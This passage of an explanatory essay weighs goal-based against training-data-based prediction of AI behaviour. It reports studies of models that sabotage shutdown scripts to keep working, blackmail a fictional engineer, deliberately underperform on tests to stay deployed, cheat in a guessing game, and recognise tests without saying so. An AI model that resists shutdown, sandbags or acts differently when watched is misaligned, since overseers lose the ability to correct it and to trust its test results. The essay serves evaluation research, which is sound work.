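Researchers can avoid the problem by training agents from scratch, as in the maze experiments, since these agents have never read anything. But Marks and colleagues point out that such agents have no characters to draw on, so any goals they acquire must arise in another way. An experiment with them could show that training can produce goals that predict new behavior, but not that a language model's blackmail comes from such a goal.

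A model trained on text with particular subjects removed is still a language model, but no filter removes everything relevant. Tice and colleagues removed discussion of AI but left in stories about prisoners who escape or employees who threaten their bosses. A model could apply what it learned from those stories to a machine facing shutdown.

A more drastic option is to train a model only on old text. talkie-lm's *talkie 13b* includes a 13-billion-parameter model trained on English text from before 1931, along with a model of the same design for comparisons with modern text. Telling a modern model to pretend it is 1930 is not a good substitute, because such prompts don't reliably remove later knowledge (*Time Machine Experiments*, 2026).

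Even old books contain plenty of blackmail, and Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, about robots that overthrow humanity, appeared in English in the 1920s. The chat version of the 1930 model also learned from another language model's judgments, which may have reintroduced some modern expectations. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) lists no historical model with more than 13 billion parameters, so if one of them didn't blackmail Kyle, it might just be bad at handling email.

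### Inventing a world

Another approach is to invent a setting that no model has read about and then control what a model reads about it. Baines and colleagues made up a sea-trading region where an AI dispatcher assigns crews to voyages, either by choosing the cheapest crew or by following a fictional charter. They trained one copy of the open model GLM-4.5-Air on documents about dispatchers who follow the charter and another on documents about dispatchers who maximize profit. They then trained both copies on the same 8,192 examples, in which following the charter and maximizing profit always led to the same choice of crew.

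These examples left the motive ambiguous, as the red doors did in the maze thought experiment by Hubinger and colleagues. When the researchers later made the charter and profit favor different crews, the first copy followed the charter 90 percent of the time and the second maximized profit 92 percent of the time. A forecaster who knew what each copy had read could have known in advance which goal to attribute to it.

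A few contrary examples were enough to weaken the effect. When Baines and colleagues changed 164 of the 8,192 examples to favor the opposite motive, the first copy followed the charter only 13 percent of the time and the second maximized profit only 46 percent of the time. The first copy still endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before. Reading about the charter raised a different model's rate of following it by 34 percentage points after training on examples, but by only 8 points after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. What a model reads in pretraining may therefore matter most when later training doesn't determine its motives, as Kutasov and colleagues think was the case with Claude 4's safety training.

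Inventing a setting doesn't remove all the associations a model already has with parts of it. Baines and colleagues acknowledge that their charter is loosely based on egalitarian principles and that models already know about maximizing profit. Such associations can persist, as when an agent was drawn to keys in mazes where they opened nothing.

### Searching the training text

Researchers can search the training text for passages that may have taught a behavior, instead of changing the text. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) estimated how much each training passage affected the probability of an answer. In one case, a person asked a model to consent to being shut down, and the model refused, saying that it enjoyed living and learning. The first influential passage the paper listed for a model with 52 billion parameters was a scene from a novel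 about the computer HAL, in which a crew member keeps a hand near the cutoff switch.

This is good evidence that the answer drew on fiction. It doesn't show whether the model had learned to want to continue or had only learned what a computer in that position tends to reply. The method also requires access to the training text. Even with that access, a search that finds nothing similar can't rule out that the model combined many passages, each with only a small effect.

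### A story in which blackmail is useless

A matched story could keep the familiar plot and remove only the reason for the blackmail. The model would read the same emails about the wipe and the affair, but Kyle could cancel the wipe in one version and nobody could in the other. A third version would add an unfamiliar way to prevent the wipe. For example, the model might read in one document that the wipe skips any machine with an open entry in the "tide log", and in another how to open an entry.

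| Version of the story | If the model is trying to prevent the wipe | If it is following a familiar plot |
|---|---|---|
| Kyle can cancel the wipe | It often blackmails Kyle | It often blackmails Kyle |
| Nobody can cancel the wipe | It rarely blackmails Kyle | It still often blackmails Kyle |
| Kyle can't cancel the wipe, but a log entry prevents it | It often opens an entry | It rarely opens an entry |

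Suppose the probability of blackmail when it would work is 0.6 under both accounts. When it wouldn't work, the probability is 0.05 under the goal account and 0.4 under the plot account. If the model blackmails Kyle in both of the first two versions, the result favors the plot account by a factor of 8 (0.24 ÷ 0.03). If it blackmails him only when that would work, the result favors the goal account by a factor of only about 1.6 (0.57 ÷ 0.36). Blackmail in fiction usually has a purpose, so a model that had learned the plot well might also not blackmail Kyle when doing so would serve no purpose.

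The log entry could provide stronger evidence for a goal. If the probability of opening an entry is 0.4 under the goal account and 0.05 under the plot account, then opening one favors the goal account by a factor of 8. The researchers would need a matched version in which the entry has no effect, in case the model opens entries in any log it reads about. They would also have to ask separate copies of the model whether blackmail or a log entry could stop the wipe, because a model that misread the emails might blackmail Kyle in the hopeless version while still trying to save itself.

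Even then, the situation would be somewhat familiar to the model, since many stories have characters who escape through a loophole. But the model could not have read that this particular loophole works, so it would have to infer that from the two documents. A forecaster relying on the training text would have to say in advance that the model had learned to look for loopholes when it faced a wipe.

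## Unclear instructions, recognized tests and missing ability

Even a careful comparison between useful and useless actions can mislead if the model misunderstands what its user wants, recognizes that it is in a test, or can't carry out the action that would serve its goal. These are confounds, factors that can produce the same result as what the experiment is meant to measure.

### Resisting shutdown to finish a task

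In 2025 Palisade Research, an organization that studies dangerous behavior in AI systems, reported that some models sabotaged a shutdown script so that they could keep solving math problems. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) summarizes the version of the study published in 2026. Thirteen models ran a command to get each new problem, and partway through they learned that running it again would shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88 to 95 percent of runs.

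An instruction to allow the shutdown lowered the rate to 0 percent for GPT-5 and 2 percent for o3, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67 percent when it was told to comply even if this interrupted its task, and fell to 2 percent when it was told that shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

These results might suggest that the models wanted to keep running. But the experimenters had also told them to solve the problems, and a shutdown would prevent that. In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), Rajamanoharan and Nanda examined this conflict by running Gemini 2.5 Pro in a similar environment, with 1,000 episodes of each version:

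| What the model was told | Episodes in which it complied at once |
|---|---|
| The next command will shut it down | 7% |
| The same, with advance notice that it must allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Shutdown comes before the math, and it should keep running the command | 100% |
| The same, and it will be wiped and replaced by a newer model | 100% |
| It should shut down after submitting its answers | 100% |

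The 7 percent in the first row counts only the episodes in which Gemini ran the command immediately. Any other action counted as a failure, even an attempt to save its work, so the remaining episodes weren't necessarily all sabotage. The third version changed two things at once, because it explained both how to comply and what took priority. Gemini had sometimes responded to the shutdown notice by doing nothing, apparently treating this as the way to accept it.

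The last row is the best evidence against a wish to keep running. Shutdown comes after the math in that setting, which removes the conflict between them without ordering the model to put shutdown first. A model that valued its own operation would have as much reason to resist after the math as during it. With no failures in 1,000 episodes, the true failure rate in that setting is probably below about 0.3 percent. The version with the threat of replacement is weaker evidence, because a model with a mild wish to survive might still obey a clear order. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time, both with the clarified instructions and when shutdown came after the task.

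In a follow-up, Palisade found that clearer instructions reduced resistance but didn't eliminate it. Google DeepMind tried Palisade's wording in its own environment and found that it worked less well than the wording in the table. Thorstad argues that Grok 4 accounts for most of the remaining problem. But Google DeepMind didn't test Grok 4, and ambiguity alone doesn't easily explain why it resisted in 67 percent of runs after being told to comply even if that meant not finishing its task. Asking Grok 4 to shut down after it finishes the task would help show whether it was protecting the task or itself.

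One commenter on Google DeepMind's study argued that the models had still reasoned in the way that worries AI safety researchers, because they recognized that a shutdown would stop them from reaching their goal and acted to prevent it. In the commenter's view, clearer instructions only outweighed that reasoning. One of the study's researchers replied that protecting a particular task is different from having a general drive for self-preservation, and that developers can control the first by stating which instructions take priority. The commenter answered that a model could be dangerous without a general drive, because it could work out in each task that staying on is useful.

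Both predict behavior from goals, but they disagree about how much danger a user-supplied goal can create. A forecaster who relies on training data can also explain the resistance to shutdown, since developers reward models for finishing tasks despite obstacles. The shutdown study is therefore weak evidence about which method predicts better.

### Five principles for designing a test

Kroiz, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *How to Design Environments for Understanding Model Motives*, drew five principles from building more than 20 test environments:

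1. The behavior should have several plausible causes, or none that is obvious.
2. It should be surprising, given what developers are known to train models to do.
3. The instructions should have only one reasonable interpretation.
4. The environment should not nudge the model toward the behavior. In one flawed design, a note from an earlier copy of the model told it to leave a file out of a report and gave it a reason to do so.
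5. The situation should be realistic. A guessing game whose source code reveals where the answer is stored looks like a hacking puzzle, so cheating there may say little about other work.

How surprising a behavior is also matters when comparing goals with training data as predictors. If honesty training would lead a model to disclose a problem, the disclosure is no evidence that a goal predicts the model's behavior better than its training data does.

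Kroiz and colleagues illustrate the principles with a test of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. Under the prompt's rules, if the model scores above 50 percent in arithmetic, its developers will not deploy it and will train it to forget some of its knowledge. DeepSeek R1 scored 50 percent or less in about 60 percent of runs, as if it were protecting itself. But the prompt also described the test as determining whether the model could be deployed, and R1 often concluded that the user wanted it to score low enough to qualify.

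The researchers removed that statement, lengthened the documentation, and moved the consequences of a high score into a list of past changes. R1 then underperformed 4.2 percent of the time, and o3's rate fell from 31.6 percent to zero. When low scores had the bad consequences instead, R1 scored that low only about 1 percent of the time, so it could do the arithmetic. Kroiz and colleagues conclude that the models sandbagged because they were confused about what the user wanted.

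The evidence for confusion is good, but the edits also made the threat easier to miss. In the list, the section on consequences was marked as removed so that models wouldn't see it, with a note that the policy still applied. A model with the goal of being deployed might have overlooked or doubted the threat.

A simpler edit kept the threat and added a sentence saying the test was meant to measure the model's maximum ability. R1 still underperformed in 50 of 143 runs, or 34.9 percent. In its reasoning, it often acknowledged the new sentence and then decided to answer half the questions wrong to be deployed. The researchers treat this as a failed clarification, but a model that knew what the user wanted and cared more about deployment could reason the same way.

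Another control could keep R1's confusing instructions but make the consequence harmless. For example, a high score might just move the model to a different list of results. If R1 underperformed just as often to stay on the first list, confusion would be the better explanation. If it stopped underperforming, the threat to its deployment probably mattered.

### Several motives in one email

*Why Did My Model Do That?*, a companion study by Singh, Kroiz and colleagues, investigated a behavior with more than one cause. The researchers asked Kimi K2.5 to improve an email seeking investment for a company in Myanmar. The company's files showed that its main client used its product for surveillance of an ethnic minority. Kimi disclosed the problem to the investors in 65 percent of runs, and in none when the researchers replaced the surveillance material with something mundane.

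Kimi's disclosure rate depended heavily on who would receive the email. It disclosed the problem 88 percent of the time to the company's board, 56 percent to a potential buyer, 29 percent to a reporter, 23 percent to a regulator and 11 percent to landlords. If Kimi had mainly wanted to stop the surveillance, it should have been at least as willing to tell the regulator as to tell the investors. Singh and colleagues conclude that Kimi was partly trying to protect people who might lose money by acting on incomplete information.

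But changing the recipient also changes what an email normally contains. People writing for a business often warn investors about legal risks but rarely tell landlords about the business's clients. Someone predicting from training data could therefore have expected much the same ranking without assuming that Kimi wanted to protect anyone.

Ethical concerns had the largest effect of any single factor. Removing the ethically troubling content lowered the rate from 65 to 35 percent, while removing legal concerns or the risk to investors lowered it by about 10 points. But when Kimi had to justify its changes to the email, it mentioned protecting investors more often than ethics (in 100 percent of cases, compared with 84 percent).

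Testing one factor at a time can also hide a real influence. Moving the company from Myanmar to Sweden made little difference until the researchers had removed other reasons to disclose:

| What remained in the files | Company in Myanmar | Company in Sweden |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 65% | 59% |
| No ethical or legal triggers | 18% | 13% |
| No ethical or legal triggers, and no sign that the company had misled investors | 19% | 3% |

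This can happen if any one of several reasons is enough to prompt disclosure. Suppose the Myanmar setting leads Kimi to disclose in 16.5 percent of the runs where nothing else would. It would raise the rate from 3 to 19 percent in the last row, but only from 59 to about 66 percent in the first, because Kimi was already disclosing in most of those runs. Both results are close to the actual rates. The same calculation gives 27 percent for the middle row, well above the actual 18, so the reasons may also affect one another.

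An edit that removes one reason for a behavior can introduce another. In the guessing game, Singh and colleagues replaced a serious assessment with a casual game to test whether evaluation pressure caused cheating. Kimi K2 Thinking's cheating rate fell from 76.8 to 56.5 percent, but the model also treated the task as a hacking puzzle more often, which probably encouraged it to cheat. The drop may therefore understate the effect of evaluation pressure.

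Researchers can reduce this problem by checking how the model interpreted each edit and by changing the same factor in several ways. *Model Incrimination*, a later paper on such investigations, points out that there is no ground truth about why a model acted, so it relies on agreement between independent experiments.

### When a model recognizes the test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can produce the behavior that either account predicts. For example, an experimenter might block a model's usual way of completing a task and leave an unapproved way open. If the model suspects a test, it may do what its safety training taught, even if it would pursue a different goal when nobody was watching. The result would then wrongly favor data-similarity prediction.

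If the model instead treats the blocked route as a puzzle, it may take the unapproved one because it infers that the experimenter wants it to. This looks like determination to reach the original goal. Gemini often interpreted the shutdown test this way. In 33 percent of the episodes in which it didn't comply at once, it considered whether the shutdown notice was part of the real challenge. The share was 89 percent when it had been told in advance that it must comply. One of the Google DeepMind researchers compared it to a player in an escape room who hears that taking the key will end the game early.

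A usefulness control doesn't solve this problem, because a model that is trying to solve a puzzle will also take an action only when it helps. The result could correctly show that a goal predicted the model's behavior in the test but still be a poor guide to what the model would do at work, where it would not be looking for a puzzle.

Current models are good at recognizing tests when someone asks them to. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models a mixture of test transcripts and records of ordinary use. It scored each model by AUROC, the chance that the model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random ordinary one. Guessing would score 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors.

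A model may recognize a test without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites UK AISI's comparison of two Claude models. When asked afterward, Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5 percent of the time, compared with 12.5 percent for Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested unprompted only 2.3 percent of the time, compared with 11.0 percent for Opus 4.5.

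Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found a similar gap in six open models. The models' internal activity differed between test prompts and ordinary ones, but at least 93.9 percent of each model's responses showed no sign of awareness. The strength of the internal signal also barely predicted which responses would mention a test. Discarding the runs in which a model mentions being tested, as Singh and colleagues did, therefore doesn't guarantee that the model was unaware in the remaining runs.

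Reading a model's internal activity is not yet a reliable alternative. Donnelly and colleagues trained a Qwen model to add a section sign (§) to its answer when it recognized a test, without discussing the test in its reasoning. They tried three kinds of interpretability tool, and none reliably predicted when the sign would appear. The sign was also an incomplete measure of test recognition. It appeared in 99.7 percent of answers to a standard multiple-choice exam but in only 0.2 percent of runs of Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* scenarios. It appeared hardly more often in those scenarios when the prompt stated that the model was being evaluated.

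Recognizing a test doesn't always change behavior. Donnelly and colleagues cite one study in which adding or removing reasoning about being tested changed how often models acted covertly, and another in which such edits had little or no effect. In the funding-email study, Kimi behaved almost identically whether or not it mentioned a possible test. Singh and colleagues suggest that Kimi noticed the setting was artificial but didn't adjust its behavior to what the researchers were measuring.

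One way to check whether models already recognize a test is to tell them that they are being tested. *Value Leakage* (2026), a study of how models' own values bias their answers, did this and found that the bias fell sharply. If the models had already been sure they were in a test, telling them should have made no difference. But it could have turned a vague suspicion into certainty, so this check can't show that the models suspected nothing.

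A second approach is to make the test harder to recognize. Souly and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, built simulated work that none of the models they tested could reliably tell from real use. But in an assessment that included Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7, UK AISI found that every model could reliably make this distinction when prompted, so it couldn't rule out that the models had behaved differently because they recognized the test. Researchers have to check realism again for each new model, especially since its pretraining data may describe similar tests.

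### Can the model do it?

As in the blocked tasks of *Instrumental Choices*, an agent may fail to act because it lacks the ability. Arghal and colleagues therefore gave their maze agent standard tests of ability before drawing conclusions about its goals. The agent did worse as the mazes became harder, but changes that didn't affect difficulty made little difference, as would be expected if its ability were limited.

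Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, developed a score that takes ability into account:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

A score of 1 means the model did as well as its abilities allowed, even if the result was poor. A score of 0 means it did no better than chance.

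In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but every measurement contained a random error. Everitt and colleagues first asked the model only to estimate one block's height and recorded its error. They then simulated a builder that made errors of the same size and always stacked the two blocks with the tallest estimated heights. This gave the result the model should achieve if it measured as carefully during the larger task.

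For example, with five blocks between 5 and 10 centimeters tall, two random blocks make a tower of 15 centimeters on average, and the two tallest make one of 17.5. Suppose a model measures well enough to build towers averaging 17 centimeters, but its towers average 16. Its score is (16 − 15) / (17 − 15), or 0.5. Comparing it with a perfect builder would give (16 − 15) / (17.5 − 15), or 0.4, and wrongly count some of its measurement errors as a lack of effort.

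None of the eight models tested got a full score on this task. All of them took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, noted that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only somewhat. In a different task, carrying out a building plan despite interruptions, no model performed perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did nearly as well as their abilities allowed.

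These models are now old, so their scores are weak evidence about current models, but the method still applies. It works only for tasks that divide into skills that researchers can test separately, and researchers have to assume that the model knows how to combine those skills. It also measures only how well a model pursues the goal in its instructions. A model that has learned to keep its work short might stop measuring early out of habit or because it is also pursuing brevity. Researchers can't tell which from the score.

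Missing ability weakens the evidence from failures much more than the evidence from successes. In the ladder example, the probability that the agent would climb was 0.8 under the goal account and 0.1 under the data account. Suppose those figures apply only to agents that can climb, and that 30 percent can. The overall probabilities become 0.24 and 0.03, so a climb still favors the goal account by a factor of 8. But a failure to climb now favors the data account by a factor of only about 1.3 (0.97 ÷ 0.76), instead of 4.5.

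| Confound | Account it can falsely favor | Matching control |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear instructions | Goal attribution, when confusion or obedience looks like a goal of the model's own | State which instruction comes first, and separately remove the conflict |
| Recognized test | Goal attribution if the model treats the test as a puzzle, or data-similarity prediction if it falls back on trained good behavior | Vary how recognizable the test is, and ask separate copies whether it is a test |
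| Missing ability | Data-similarity prediction, when the model repeats a familiar action because it can't do the new one | Tell the model to take the new action, or test each skill it needs |

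## Writing down the predictions before the result

Good controls make a result easier to interpret, but an observer can still change a prediction to fit it. After seeing the result, an observer who predicts from goals can name a different goal, and one who predicts from training data can name a different way in which two situations are alike.

Suppose developers train a robot vacuum in hundreds of rooms and reward it for clean floors. They then test it with a full dust bin, next to an emptying station it knows how to use but has never needed. An observer who thinks it wants clean floors expects it to use the station. An observer who predicts from its training expects it to keep vacuuming. Instead, it drives to its charging dock and stays there.

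Neither observer expected this, but both can explain it afterward. The goal observer says the robot wants to protect its motor, which a full bin could damage. The training-data observer says the full-bin light resembles the low-battery light, which always sent the robot to its dock in training. If the robot had used the station instead, the training-data observer could have said the station looks like the dock.

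Either explanation may be true, and revising an idea after a surprise is normal in science. But the surprise can't also count as evidence for the revised idea, so the developers need a new test. They could switch on a light that the robot has learned is harmless. A robot that is protecting its motor should keep cleaning, while one that docks at any light should dock.

### What a vague prediction costs

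An observer can also protect an account in advance by making its predictions so broad that no result could contradict them. In the ladder example, the goal account gave each use of the ladder a probability of 0.8, and the data account gave it 0.1. Suppose the agent uses the ladder in one of ten independent trials. That result has a probability of about 0.000004 under the goal account and 0.39 under the data account, which makes it about 95,000 times more likely under the data account.

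Suppose the goal observer had said only that the agent might use the ladder. One way to quantify that prediction is to treat every rate of use from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely. Each count from zero to ten then has a probability of 1/11, or about 0.09, and the result favors the other account by only about 4 to 1.

| Uses in ten trials | Goal account that predicted 0.8, against the data account | Goal account that spread its probability evenly, against the data account |
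|---|---|---|
| 1 | Loses by about 95,000 to 1 | Loses by about 4 to 1 |
| 3 | Loses by about 73 to 1 | Wins by about 1.6 to 1 |
| 8 | Wins by about 830,000 to 1 | Wins by about 250,000 to 1 |

In return for this protection, the vague version gets less credit when the agent does use the ladder often. If the agent uses it eight times in ten, the vague version gets about 30 percent as much credit as the specific one. This ratio multiplies across independent environments, so after five with the same result, the specific version would be ahead by about 400 to 1.

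The row for three uses shows why both accounts have to be equally specific. The vague goal account wins there only because the data account predicted a specific rate that turned out too low. Wanting to reach the target doesn't imply that an agent will use a ladder three times in ten.

### What researchers expected of emergent misalignment

Before releasing their emergent misalignment results, Betley and colleagues surveyed researchers on how surprising they would find various possible results, including the real ones. The researchers found the real results highly surprising.

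That surprise counts against both methods as researchers then used them. Someone predicting from the fine-tuning data would most naturally have expected more insecure code. Someone predicting from goals would have needed to know what goal a model learns from insecure code, and the data didn't state one. But to show which method did worse, respondents would have to say which one they were using and give a probability for each outcome.

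Both methods can now explain the result. Owain Evans, who led the research, told Qureshi (2026) that fine-tuning changes the character the model plays, which is much the same explanation as the persona selection model's. But he also said that neural networks can learn very specific behaviors, and that nobody can fully explain why this one spread. So the same background knowledge could also have explained a model that wrote insecure code but otherwise behaved well.

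The explanation based on training data also changed to fit new results. Li and colleagues had found that prompts closer to the fine-tuning data drew more harmful answers. But when they paraphrased prompts or added random text, distance from the data no longer predicted how the harmfulness would change. They replaced distance with a direction in the original model's internal activity, fitted to the fine-tuned models' harmfulness scores on the unaltered prompts. The new measure predicted the changes better, but nobody could have calculated it before fine-tuning the models.

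### Recorded forecasts for one maze agent

Alex Turner's team recorded its predictions while studying a single network, the cheese-seeking mouse that Turner later used as an example in arguing against Krakovna and Kramar. Before publishing the results, Turner (writing as TurnTrout) described the mouse's training in *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results*, invited readers to make forecasts, and promised to publish the results whether or not they were impressive.

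The replies show how hard it is to write good questions. Readers had to divide 100 percent among three possibilities: the network plans for a single objective, it has several goals that are active in different contexts, or it has "something else weirder". One reader gave 0.5 percent to the single objective and 99 percent to "something else weirder", an option that rules out very little.

Readers were also asked how likely the team was to conclude that the network combined a policy for reaching the cheese with one for reaching the top right corner. One reader, who admitted having already discussed the results with the team, said 65 percent. The reader who had favored the weirder option refused to give a number and told the team to conclude what it wanted. The objection was fair because the team would have been judging its own theory. Asking how often the mouse reaches the cheese would have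 avoided the problem.

*Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* reports that four features of the maze predicted with 83.3 percent accuracy whether the mouse would reach the cheese, compared with 69.1 percent for always guessing that it would. Before the project, Turner had proposed testing whether the straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after accounting for the length of the path. If the mouse simply preferred to get cheese sooner, only the path length would matter. The analysis suggested that straight-line distance did matter, as Turner had predicted.

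The team also expected the mouse to choose the cheese less often at forks farther from the top right corner, because those forks are less like the ones in training, but the estimated effect was in the opposite direction.

A later analysis by Peli, a member of the team, weakened both findings. The unexpected effect appeared to be a statistical artifact. The evidence for the predicted effect was weak, because in a second batch of 10,000 runs the forecasts were no less accurate without straight-line distance. Recording a prediction keeps researchers from revising it after they see the result, but they still need to repeat the experiment to check that the result holds.

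Peli's analysis also shows that real data can give each side many measures to choose from. It tested 11 measures of the mazes, including step and straight-line distances to a corner square and to a larger corner area. Six of them, used alone, predicted the outcome better than always guessing the more common one. An observer who could choose among them after seeing the result would have a good chance of finding a kind of similarity that fit.

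Peli suggested a goal account in which the mouse values being near the corner at every step, values reaching the cheese, discounts the future, and doesn't know that reaching the cheese ends the game. Peli doubted that this account would hold up in detail. Each added condition makes the account fit the known results better, but that fit is weak evidence for the account until it also predicts new results.

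### Ten sets of instructions for one forecaster

Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing written theories against each other in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*. They trained three language models to show more of one trait, such as cooperation or narcissism, and measured how 23 other traits changed.

They asked Claude Opus 5.5 to predict these changes under ten sets of instructions. One set told it to assume that fine-tuning teaches a surface style, such as warmth or hedging, another told it to assume that fine-tuning shifts the assistant's persona, and two gave it no theory. Claude could read the test questions and scoring rules, but not the results or the forecasts made under other instructions.

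The correlations between forecasts and results ranged from about 0.21 to 0.35, and no theory clearly improved the forecasts. Three runs with the same instructions and no theory had correlations from 0.29 to 0.35, so chance could account for much of the difference between theories.

A much simpler forecast, which predicted that each trait would change by the average amount it had changed when the same model was trained on other traits, did better. Its correlation with the results was 0.58. This forecast used measurements that Claude did not have, so the comparison doesn't refute the theories, but it does show that much of the change had little to do with the trait being trained. A theory that predicts those changes well may only describe the general effects of fine-tuning.

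The experiment can't show whether goals or training data better predict behavior, because none of the instructions told Claude to name a goal and work out which actions would achieve it. Correlation also doesn't measure whether the predicted changes were the right size. The theory based on human psychology typically predicted larger changes than occurred, but this did not lower its score.

### A protocol for comparing the two methods

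A fair comparison would fix these points before anyone runs the test:

1. **The goal.** The goal side states what the system wants, what it believes about the situation, and what evidence supports both claims.
2. **The similarity measure.** The data side states how it will measure similarity and which training data it may use.
3. **Information and freedom to fit.** Both sides get the same earlier results and a similar number of adjustable settings.
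4. **The score.** Both sides give probabilities for the same observable actions, and agree on how to score them.
5. **The forecasters.** Nobody who has seen the results makes a forecast, and the same applies to AI systems.
6. **The environments.** A third party designs them, without knowing either side's forecasts.

Different similarity measures can produce different forecasts, even when all of them could be called predictions from the training data. In one task in *From Data to Behavior* (2026), a Qwen model showed an unintended behavior at a rate of 63.4 percent after fine-tuning. Checks for keywords and for meaning predicted 0 percent, while a method using the model's internal representations predicted 23.2 percent.

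Forecasters who predict from the training data also have to say whether they will judge examples separately or together. Evans told Qureshi about a model fine-tuned on 90 harmless facts, such as a favorite composer, that together matched Adolf Hitler's biography. The model then identified itself as Hitler and expressed his political views. A forecaster checking one example at a time would have found no sign of a problem.

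Both sides should have the same freedom to fit their accounts to data, because a model with many adjustable numbers can match many different results. Brown and Young fitted 57 such numbers to some maze agents before predicting the choices of others, so a goal account competing with their model should be able to learn from the same agents. AI forecasters also need equal time to reason. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, found that Claude Opus 5.5's forecasts and the actual results shared 35 percent of their variation at its lowest reasoning setting and 49 percent at its highest. All five models they tested also underestimated large changes, so a side that relied on AI forecasters might lose credit when such a change occurred.

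### Choosing a score

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better.

In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) used this score to test predictions about whether fine-tuning a model on a given dataset would increase a particular kind of misbehavior, such as deception. They kept the five most capable models and some of the datasets for the final test. Their best forecaster combined four pieces of information: how often that misbehavior had emerged in earlier training, how strongly the dataset pushed toward it, how broadly the dataset pushed toward misbehavior in general, and how the model behaved before fine-tuning.

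When Chen and colleagues gave the same four numbers to GPT-5.6 Sol, it ranked the cases by risk almost as well as their forecaster did (AUROC of 0.785 versus 0.801). But its Brier score was much worse (0.206 versus 0.134). Misbehavior increased in about 22 percent of cases, so answering 22 percent every time would have scored about 0.17, better than GPT-5.6 Sol. An experimenter who chose the score afterward could report either that the two were nearly equal or that GPT-5.6 Sol was clearly worse.

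When one forecaster predicts from goals and another from training data, a natural score for each is the logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual result, because the difference between their total scores is the logarithm of the Bayes factor. Forecasters should avoid probabilities of exactly 0 or 1, since a single mistake would then give them a score of negative infinity.

### Keeping forecasters blind

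An AI forecaster's training data may already include the result. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) reduced this risk by having a model compare pairs of research ideas in which at least one was published after the model's knowledge cutoff.

Checking what a model already knows is harder. *Can frontier models autocomplete safety research* first asked models whether they recognized the papers whose experiments they had to predict. Claude Haiku 4.5 said it recognized a paper published after Haiku's own release. The experimenters then gave models each paper's title and asked them to name its authors. Three models named four of *Conditional misalignment*'s five authors, probably because those four had also worked on the original emergent misalignment paper.

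A commenter suggested asking the forecaster for as many details of each paper as possible and comparing the answers with guesses from a model trained before the paper came out. The danger is that the forecaster already knows the findings, so this is a better check than asking who wrote the paper, which someone can know without knowing what it found.

### Agreeing on the test

Preregistration means filing a dated plan, with predictions and analysis methods, before collecting the data, as Vaid did for the experiments on cheating in teams. It exposes later changes to the plan but doesn't make the plan fair, because a team could preregister a careful version of the account it favors and a weak version of the rival account.

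Adversarial collaboration addresses this by having people who disagree design the test together. Each side writes down its predictions, and both agree beforehand which results would count against them. They should also agree in advance how to check likely excuses, such as the claim that the agent misunderstood ladders.

A commenter on Peli's analysis predicted that, as such agents improved, describing the mouse as pursuing cheese would become simpler and more accurate than Turner's kind of explanation. To test this, the two sides would have to agree on which improved agents to train, how to measure their performance, and what each account predicts for them.

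The third party could design more environments than the experiment needs and collect both sides' forecasts for all of them. The experimenters would then run only the environments where the forecasts differ by at least an agreed amount. This would avoid runs that can't show which method predicts better, but the results would provide little evidence of how often the two methods disagree in ordinary use.

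The forecasts should also stay private until the tests are over, because an agent with internet access might read them. A cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the forecast file, can prove later that nobody changed the file.

### When the training data is secret

Giving both sides equal information is hardest with commercial models, because their developers generally don't publish the training data. The side predicting from goals can read the model's instructions and watch what it does, while the side predicting from training data has to guess what that data contained. If the second side loses, it may be because it lacked the evidence its method depends on.

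Researchers can avoid this by testing a model like Olmo 3, whose training process is public, but the result may not hold for more capable systems. A developer could also run the data side's similarity measure on its private data and release only the scores. An independent auditor would have to confirm that the search covered every stage of training, including records of what the model did during reinforcement learning.

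Publishing the data would be simpler. Chen and colleagues point to Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project that developers publish their training data but not their models' weights. Researchers who predict behavior from training data could then make their forecasts without a developer's help, but searching the data would still be a huge job. Chen and colleagues tested their forecaster only on fine-tuning sets of 1,000 examples, so they have not shown that it would work on the full training data of a commercial model.
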